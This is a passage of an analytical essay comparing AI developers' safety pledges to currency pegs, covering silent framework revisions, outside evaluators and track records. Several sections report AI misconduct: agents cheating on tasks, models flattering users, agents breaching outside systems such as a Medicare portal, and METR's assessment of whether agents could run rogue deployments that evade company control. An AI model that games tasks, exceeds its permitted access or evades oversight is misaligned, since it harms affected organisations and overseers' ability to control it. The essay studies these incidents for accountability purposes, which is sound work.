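Zhu then checked what a reader would learn from each developer's own account of its revision. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Its change log included both phrases, so Zhu counted the change as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. Its log listed "adjusting the update cadence" without indicating the direction, so Zhu counted the change as partly announced. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to access its models. The next version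 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and Zhu counted the change as silent because none of the twelve items in the change log covered it.

If M is the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partly announced and S the number that were silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (P + S) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Microsoft made 21 material changes, of which 5 were partly announced and 13 silent. Its strict rate is therefore 18/21, or 86%, and its lenient rate is 13/21, or 62%. The figures for all eight revisions that came with an account are these:

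| Revision | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
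| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four revisions were xAI's. It published no account of any of them, so it has no rate, which does not reflect well on the company.

Longer explanations did little to increase the share of changes that developers announced. Anthropic clearly announced 28 of 86 changes in its account of version 3.0, which ran to about 14,000 words. DeepMind announced 14 of 27 in its 358-word account of version 3.1. Developers that listed more separate items tended to omit less, although eight revisions are too few to be confident of that.

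Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%. That would probably be too generous, since a new promise to write a report may not make up for a lost promise to pause. Still, the 75% does not show that frameworks as a whole have become that much weaker.

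Weakenings were also harder to find out about. On the strict reading, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, though several of those seven had only two or four strengthenings to compare. On the lenient reading the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. Developers apparently mention the commitments they loosen about as often as those they tighten, but describe the loosening less clearly. Zhu does not infer that they mean to hide anything, and suggests that change-log writers may simply be keen on the new parts.

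All these numbers depend on difficult judgements. Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, assisted with the first round of coding. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and held the hypothesis, then settled the disputed cases alone. No other person coded the changes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went. Agreement on whether the developer had announced them was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

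Most of those disagreements were about the line between announced and partly announced, which affects the strict rate. But the lenient rate depends more on how the disputed commitments are coded. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu reviewed the disputed codes, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured other industries' standards in the same way, so it is unclear how unusual these rates are.

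### The threshold that lost its "2x"

One of DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research itself. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, a model reached the threshold if it had been used, or could be used, to accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, the model must have been used in this way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened", but Zhu counted the change as a weakening that DeepMind had partly announced.

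Suppose that AI progress ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024, at 1.5 times that pace in 2025 and at 2.2 times the original pace in 2026. The old wording compares progress with 2020 to 2024, so the pace has more than doubled and passed the suggested mark. Under the new wording, someone first has to decide which years count as historical. The 2026 pace is only about 1.5 times the 2025 pace, but about twice the average from 2020 to 2025. That person then has to decide whether either figure is substantial, and DeepMind no longer offers an example.

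The old threshold was also harder to check than a dollar peg, because the "e.g." made the doubling only an illustration and there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI progress. Zhu's rules treat such examples as illustrative, so the removal of the base years is a stronger reason than the removal of "2x" to call the change a weakening. The shift from what a model can do to what people have done with it may matter more than either removal, because a capable model no longer reaches the threshold until someone has used it. However, DeepMind's next revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened and had the lowest strict rate of the eight.

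When a government devalues a pegged currency, everyone notices, because traders see the new price within minutes and people who hold the currency lose money. A developer can change its safety target less visibly, by uploading a new file. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without giving them a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but in one file Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that equalled the best existing ones without surpassing them.

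People who read only the current text will take it as the promise, and a developer that loosens a threshold before reaching it never has to break its pledge. Developers could make such changes visible by publishing a marked-up copy with every revision. Anthropic has done this for most of its recent revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Someone would still have to read the copy and work out which edits matter.

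## What rivals and outside testers can observe

A reader who has found the current text of a promise still has to find out whether the promiser can keep it. In the first half of 1997, anyone could look up the Thai baht's exchange rate and see that the Bank of Thailand was holding its peg. The bank also announced the size of its foreign reserves, but not how much of them it had already promised to hand over.

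### The reserves Thailand had already promised

The Bank of Thailand had made these promises through forward contracts, agreements to deliver a currency on a later date at a price fixed now. Suppose traders sell 5 billion crowns in the invented country, which has $20 billion in reserves. If the central bank pays at once, its reserves fall to $15 billion, and the next published figure shows the loss. If it instead agrees to deliver the $5 billion in six months, its published reserves stay at $20 billion, although only $15 billion is still free to defend the peg. If the government devalues the crown by 10% in the meantime, the bank must still hand over $5 billion for crowns now worth $4.5 billion.

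Traders attacked the baht heavily in mid-May 1997. On 26 June the Bank of Thailand announced reserves of $33.3 billion, only $4 billion less than before the attack. That figure left out $23.4 billion in forward contracts, according to *Currency and Financial Crises*, a study of the Thai case. Subtracting them leaves about $9.9 billion, less than a third of the published figure. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco puts official reserves in June at $30.9 billion, which would leave $7.5 billion. The Bank of Thailand let the baht float on 2 July and reported the forward contracts in August.

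Even the finance minister, Thanong, had not known how much of the reserves was tied up. Business Standard reports that he had just taken the job when he drove to the central bank to demand the numbers. He was horrified to find that its chief currency trader had tied up most of the reserves with his superiors' approval.

The importance of the secrecy can be overstated. The IMF's *Asian Flu* quotes a Thai inquiry, the Nukul Commission, which concluded in 1998 that any ordinary person could have seen by early 1997 that the peg was beyond saving. That conclusion involves some hindsight, but if it is right, the hidden forward contracts affected when the peg broke more than whether it broke. The contracts were also not hidden from everyone, since each had someone on the other side. Traders who had bet against the baht knew about their own contracts, while a Thai company deciding whether to borrow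 in dollars had only the published reserves figure.

In 1999 the IMF extended its Special Data Dissemination Standard, a voluntary set of rules on economic statistics. Countries that join must now publish a standard form every month, within a month of the date it covers. The form lists their official reserves, the foreign currency they are due to pay out over the next year (including under forward contracts), and payments that might fall due, for example on guarantees. With such a form for May 1997, a reader could have subtracted the payments due from the reserves.

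The exchange rate shows whether a central bank is keeping its promise today, and its usable reserves show how much longer it can afford to. Similarly, a test of a released model may show that it behaves as its developer promised, but not whether the safeguards for the next model will be ready or how long the company could bear to wait for them. A developer may also have obligations that resemble a central bank's forward contracts, such as launch dates promised to large customers or payments due on data centres. These make a later delay more expensive, and outsiders seldom see them.

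### Who can check which pledge

| What the pledge covers | Who can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How a released model behaves | Anyone who can use it, including rivals | The tester has to guess which situations matter |
| What a model can do with its safeguards off | Testers with special access | The result leaves open how good the safeguards are |
| Training runs and the company's internal use of AI | Staff and invited evaluators | The developer usually has some say over what they publish |
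| Security of the model's weights | Staff and invited auditors | A full account of the defences could help a thief |
| A decision to hold a model back | Staff and invited evaluators | To outsiders, a model that is waiting looks the same as one that doesn't exist |

Only the first row is much like an exchange rate. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can also attempt what the second row describes. The pledges likely to burden a developer most, on security and on pausing, are near the bottom. People outside OpenAI learned from its own announcement that it paused work on Astra in August 2026.

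### Testing released models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Each company used its in-house tests to put the other's models in simulated situations and check for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery of the user and willingness to help with abuse. Each gave the other special access for the tests, with some safety filters relaxed.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. A summary of Anthropic's half, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, shows that OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. The Claude models were more cautious but also tended to flatter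 users, sometimes to the point of confirming their delusions.

VentureBeat also reports that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to attempts to trick them into bypassing their safeguards. o4-mini therefore did well in one result and badly in another, which is a reason to distrust any single score for a model's safety.

The exercise has little bearing on any particular pledge. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to test models before release, but these models were already on sale. Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, but most of these tests measured what it was willing to do.

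Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) in early December without needing any rival's cooperation. The tracker measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate at 62.8%, so one model's score is a poor guide to how its maker's other models behave.

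Gray Swan's figures don't clearly break any developer's pledge. The closest case is xAI's former 50% limit on lying, but that limit applied to a different test, and xAI had dropped it six months earlier. Developers would face more pressure from such figures if they had promised to keep them below a stated limit.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The conditions favoured the newer models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start. The institute still considered that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" capability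 rating for both.

OpenAI had already announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the outside test confirmed an admission. An outside test would be worth more when a developer says that a model falls short of a threshold, because the developer then has something to gain from being wrong. The test was also run with the safeguards off, so it could not check OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release.

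### Can a rival be a fair inspector?

A company that tests a competitor's model may win customers if it finds something wrong. It can choose scenarios in which its own models do well, or describe an ordinary weakness as alarming. Two companies that test each other might instead be lenient, each hoping the other will be too.

The 2025 exercise offers some reassurance about the first danger. Anthropic published a comparison in which a model from its rival OpenAI beat its own flagship, and a finding against the tester's interest deserves extra weight. Its finding that other OpenAI models were worse than Claude deserves less weight until someone else repeats the test. Because the models were public, others could repeat at least part of it, which makes Anthropic's motives matter less.

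Like rival AI companies, speculators who look for weaknesses in a peg have a stake in what they find. But others don't have to rely on what speculators say, because speculators lose money if they are wrong. A rival AI company that publishes an unfair test risks only some of its reputation, unless the other company retaliates.

Access is a bigger limitation than bias. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic revoked the special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use. No company is likely to let a competitor examine its training runs, because they would reveal commercial secrets. Rivals are therefore mostly limited to testing released models, which Gray Swan and others can test anyway.

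### What Australia learned, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

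Outsiders had a good opportunity to discover this internal accident for themselves, because the agent had left the developer's own systems and entered a government's. Yet the government seems to have known nothing about it for about three months. Outsiders have even less to find when an accident stays on the developer's own computers.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists similar disclosures from other companies. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, 2026).

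These incident counts are a poor way to compare companies. A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither, and an incident that outsiders cannot detect and the company does not disclose is not counted.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders need access inside a company to check the lower rows of the table. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could have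 started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them.

The companies had no right to block the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw unannounced until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. METR disclosed this and its need to stay on good terms with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solid enough nor important enough to defend, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report provides useful evidence about the industry's risks but little about which of the four companies are keeping their pledges.

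In September Amodei promised in an essay that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Within hours, the heads of SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, although Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wondered whether they agreed on what "embedded" evaluators would be. Anthropic published its version on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, a non-profit, have desks, equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic's offices. The company is also working with SecureBio, another non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

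Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details. METR may then disclose that it removed something and whether its conclusions depended on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a stricter, earlier agreement that let Anthropic block the review altogether, but Anthropic removed nothing. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, though, so they had less sensitive information to reveal.

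In METR's first big study with deeper access, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

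That is a sensible reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement where it cannot see the data. METR did at least list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

The study also produced the clearest case so far of insiders checking a developer's account of its own threshold. In its public risk report for August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

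In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

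The difference between Anthropic's public and private reports is the closest parallel in AI to the Bank of Thailand's two sets of figures, but it is a mild one. An estimate just under two is consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2", whereas Thailand's usable reserves were less than a third of what it announced. Anthropic had also given the private version to the people who then described the difference. Still, someone who read only the public report would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own staff did.

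### How independent is an invited evaluator?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few people and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people from auditing Anthropic.

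METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to AI developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. A body that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have written that review. METR accepts free use of companies' models, but it is funded by donations.

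The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot send away its supervisor, whose power comes from the law, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR knows it. The real test will come when evaluators find something the company badly wants to keep quiet. Amodei's proposals for legislation include embedded evaluators, which could take away his choice to end their access.

An evaluator also needs specific claims to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly told reporters that access is of little use without expertise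 and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### The auditors due by New Year

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would bring outside inspectors to all six companies that signed it in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business used to be xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Under the Accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

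The Accord came without dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Due by | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

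The auditors are due a month before the internal standards they will presumably use, and they have no deadline for finishing their work. The whole arrangement is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The board committee could still be useful. Thailand's finance minister had to drive across town to learn what the central bank's chief trader had done, and a director of an AI company may be just as badly informed about a training run. But rivals, customers and the public learn nothing from an auditor's report to the board unless the company publishes it. The IMF's form is useful to outsiders because countries publish the same items, including unwelcome ones, on the same schedule. The six companies could do something similar by publishing each audit's scope, main findings and unresolved problems.

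For now, outsiders will be able to check only the simplest parts of the pledges. By the start of January, they can see whether each company has announced its roadmap and named its auditor.

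## What a record of kept promises proves

People who cannot see inside an institution can still look at its record. A central bank that has held its peg for ten years seems more trustworthy than one that announced its peg last month. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard the peg was to hold.

Suppose a government may be one of two kinds. A committed government holds its peg whatever happens, while an opportunistic one holds it only as long as that pays. Let p be the probability that observers give to the government being committed, and q the chance that an opportunist would also have held the peg through the latest test. If the peg holds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

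p' = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p starts at 0.3. If half of all opportunists would fail a hard test, q is 0.5, and passing the test raises p to 0.46. Passing an easy test, with q at 0.9, raises p only to 0.32. A government would have to pass seven easy tests in a row to gain as much trust as it would from passing one hard test.

The formula assumes that a committed government never breaks its word, so a single broken promise proves that a government is not committed. But real institutions, even committed ones, sometimes break promises through disorganization. If committed institutions break 5% of their easy promises and opportunists break 10%, one broken promise lowers p from 0.3 to about 0.18. Breaking an easy promise can therefore be stronger evidence than keeping one.

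### Why an opportunist may behave well for years

Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, added this kind of doubt to Barro and Gordon's model of inflation. In their model, an opportunistic government knows that people are watching, so it may keep its promise in order to pass for a committed one.

In the earlier example, the government chooses between zero inflation and 4%, and choosing 4% always improves its position by 4 in the current year. Suppose it will be in office for ten years and p starts at 0.3. In the tenth year, an opportunist inflates because its reputation can no longer help it. In the ninth year, it has to weigh the immediate gain of 4 against its reputation. If it inflates, people know it is an opportunist and expect 4% the next year. If it holds back, they expect less, which improves its position in the tenth year by 8 × p'. Holding back is therefore worthwhile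 only if p' is at least 0.5.

If every opportunist held back in the ninth year, observers would learn nothing from restraint, so p' would stay at 0.3 and restraint would save only 2.4. If no opportunist held back, observers would take restraint as proof of commitment, and restraint would save 8. In equilibrium, an opportunist holds back with a probability of 43%, which brings p' to 0.5.

In each of the first eight years it has more to lose, so it is certain to keep its promise. But q is then 1, so eight years of stable prices give the public no new evidence about its government, and p is still 0.3. According to Driffill's *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, a central result of this research is that doubt about a government's aims can keep inflation at zero for most of the game without any formal commitment.

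Governments don't usually know their last year in office so exactly, and a less definite end would make the pattern less clear. The logic still matters for AI developers, because reputation restrains an opportunist only while it expects to need that reputation later. A developer that believed its next model would settle the race for good would be in much the same position as the government in its tenth year, and its past behaviour would be a poor guide to what it did next.

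### A defence that leaves the defender weaker

Keeping a promise through a hard test can make it less credible, as Masson and Drazen (1994) showed in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*. In their model, even a tough government devalues if unemployment gets too high. Holding the peg through a bad year shows that the government is serious, but it also raises unemployment. If unemployment is slow to fall, the government begins the next year closer to the point at which it would devalue.

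As an example with invented numbers, suppose observers put p, the probability that the government is committed, at 0.3. In an ordinary year a committed government is certain to hold the peg and an opportunist has a 50% chance, so the peg's credibility is 65%. The government then passes a hard test, and p rises to 0.46. If the defence has not hurt the economy, credibility rises to 73%. But if it has raised unemployment so much that a committed government now has only a 60% chance of holding the peg, and an opportunist 10%, credibility falls to 33%, even though observers now think the government is more likely to be committed.

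Masson and Drazen tested this on the gap between French and German interest rates, which widens when investors fear a devaluation. France was holding the franc to the mark while unemployment was high. The data supported the model's prediction that a tough policy could later make the promise not to devalue less credible. The gap reflects investors' fears, which can be wrong. France did not devalue against the mark again after January 1987, although in August 1993 the members of the European Monetary System had to widen most of its exchange-rate bands to 15% either side.

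*Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?* makes a related point about public debt. A shock sometimes leaves a government no option but to default, and appointing a tougher policymaker need not make such a government's promises more believable. Likewise, a developer could sincerely promise a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

The argument depends on the damage lasting. A developer that permanently loses customers by pausing will be in a worse position to pause again. But a pause might also make the next one easier. The monitoring that OpenAI built while it held back work on Astra may be usable for later models. If so, the usual conclusion that passing a hard test builds trust would still hold.

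### How long pegs last

In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995), Obstfeld and Rogoff argued that rich countries nearly always have the resources to defend a peg, but that doing so can do great harm to the economy if markets doubt the government's will to defend it. Apart from some small tourist economies, oil states and dependent principalities, they counted "literally only a handful of countries" that had kept a tight peg for five years or more. In *Explaining the duration of exchange-rate pegs*, Klein and Marion (1997) studied Latin America and the Caribbean, where many pegs ended very quickly and a smaller number lasted a long time.

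Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They followed 125 countries from 1973 to 2004 and counted a currency as pegged in a given year if its month-end rate stayed within a band of 2% either side all year. Of the 398 pegs, 44% lasted only one year and 30% lasted at least five. The median peg lasted two years. Obstfeld and Rogoff had written just after crises in Europe, Mexico and French-speaking Africa, when long-lasting pegs were unusually scarce. An average of 17 countries had a peg at least five years old between 1994 and 1998, but 36 did by 2000.

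A peg's chance of surviving another year also rises with its age, as Bayes' rule would lead one to expect. Suppose that 30% of new pegs are sturdy and never break, and that each of the others has a 37% chance of surviving any given year. This invented population comes close to the real figures:

| | Klein and Shambaugh's pegs | Invented population |
|---|---|---|
| Survive into a second year | 56% | 56% |
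| Of those, survive into a third | 71% | 71% |
| Of those, survive into a fourth | More than 85% | 85% |
| Last at least five years | 30% | 31% |

The first two rows match because the 30% and 37% were chosen to fit them, but the last two rows could have failed to match. No peg in the invented population gets stronger as it ages. The fragile ones drop out, so sturdy pegs make up 30% of the surviving pegs at the start, 54% in the second year and 89% in the fourth. Someone who knew only the pegs' ages could reasonably trust the older ones more.

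The example is too simple, because sturdy pegs do sometimes break, as some did in the mid-1990s. Real pegs may also become harder to leave with time. *Pegged exchange rate regimes* found that the crises that occur when countries leave a peg are worse after long pegs. Survival rates alone cannot distinguish this effect from the effect of fragile pegs dropping out.

Governments sometimes peg again after a peg breaks. More than half of the floating periods in Klein and Shambaugh's data ended within three years, many of them with a new peg. Klein and Shambaugh count a devaluation followed by a new peg as two pegs, while some other researchers count it as one continuous policy. When a developer misses a pledge and then issues a revised one, these can likewise be counted as two pledges or as one continuous pledge. Someone who relied on the original terms has good reason to count them as two.

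### Conduct and announcements

Klein and Shambaugh relied on how exchange rates behaved because government announcements are often wrong. Calvo and Reinhart had shown in 2002 that many governments that claimed to let their currencies float were working to hold them steady. Alesina and Wagner, in *Choosing (and Reneging on) Exchange Rate Regimes* (2006), found that countries with weak institutions often abandon the pegs they announce, while countries with better institutions tend to manage their currencies more than they admit. They suggested that the second group may be trying to set itself apart from countries that cannot keep their promises.

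A steady exchange rate can also be luck, so Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger looked at central bank reserves too. Under their method, a steady currency may not count as pegged if reserves hardly move, because the bank may have done nothing to keep it steady. The method may still classify a currency that moves somewhat as pegged if the bank has been buying and selling heavily to limit the movement.

Under their method, a developer would earn little credit for honouring a capability threshold that none of its models has approached. Stronger evidence would be something the developer gave up, such as a delayed launch, a lost contract, or computing power diverted from products. Even this method misses some failures. Klein and Shambaugh could not identify pegs that governments attempted and lost within a calendar year, and a developer's private decision to drop a safeguard would be just as hard to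 find.

### What AI developers have done so far

The table below lists some of the best-known pledges that have come due. The last column gives a rough judgement of how much a company that cared only about its own advantage would have lost by keeping the pledge at the time. These judgements don't depend on whether the pledge was actually kept.

| Date | Pledge | What happened | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
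| July 2023 | OpenAI promises a fifth of the computing power it has secured so far, over four years, to aligning future AI | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share | Hard: product teams wanted the same chips |
| February 2025 | xAI promises to revise its draft safety framework within three months | xAI published it in August, about three months late | Easy: it had to finish a document |
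| March 2025 | Google had promised the White House to report on significant new models | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a first report about three weeks later, saying the early release was experimental | Easy |
| May 2025 | Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for models that might help to make biological weapons | Anthropic switched them on for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that risk | Moderate: the safeguards had a cost, but they were ready and the launch went ahead |
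| August 2025 | xAI sets its 50% limit on lying | xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit and said the limit did not apply | Moderate: complying meant delaying or retraining a product |
| 2024 to 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had banned military uses | All four gradually reversed course | Hard once armed forces wanted to buy |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance | Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and lost the contract | Hard |
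| August 2026 | OpenAI had promised stricter controls for models with "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra, then rated the model Critical | Hard |

Of the four hard pledges, two were kept and two were not. Both easy ones were late, which is odd if promises are broken because they are hard to keep. Neither delay did much harm in itself. But a company that is late with a document may be disorganised or may not care much about the promise, and either would be some reason to doubt its harder pledges.

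OpenAI's record is mixed. It seems to have left its alignment team short of computing power in 2023 and 2024, yet it accepted a costly interruption in 2026. The use of Bayes' rule above assumes that a promiser's character is fixed, but a company's leaders, staff and finances change. The same problem arises with a peg when a new government takes over. After such changes, old evidence should count for less.

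Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon contract looks like the clearest hard test in the table, because the company gave up a known customer. But the limits it defended were narrow, and a company can lose business to keep a promise that still allows much of what people hoped it would prevent. Reports linked Anthropic's models to an American strike that killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the models, but maintained that the use broke none of the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

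Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards met its pledge as it then stood, but about a week before switching them on, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop some kinds of insider from stealing a model.

It is harder to say whether the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 counts as a kept promise. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Withholding its best model from most customers must have cost the company sales, but it is not obvious that any earlier pledge required this. A less scrupulous company might also have held the model back, for fear of being blamed for a wave of hacking. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable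 5, to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. A developer gives up less by promising to withhold a model if the government is ready to block its release anyway.

The table also leaves out kept promises that nobody noticed and breaches that outsiders never discovered. Journalists have more reason to report a missed deadline than a met one, so a list drawn from public reports probably makes developers look less reliable on small matters than they are. It could make them look more reliable than they are on security and internal testing, where outsiders see least.

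### A third-party review of safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares companies more systematically. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, research, test results and news reports. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection.

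Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They judged each company against an absolute standard and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area, and then averaged the areas:

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
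| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) emphasised the study's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now made pausing depend on what competitors did.

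The grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their word. They mix commitments with test scores, research output and lobbying, so a company could improve its grade without keeping any more of its promises. Anthropic came first although it was one of the four that had retreated. Small differences in grade also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was about 0.02 short of a C+.

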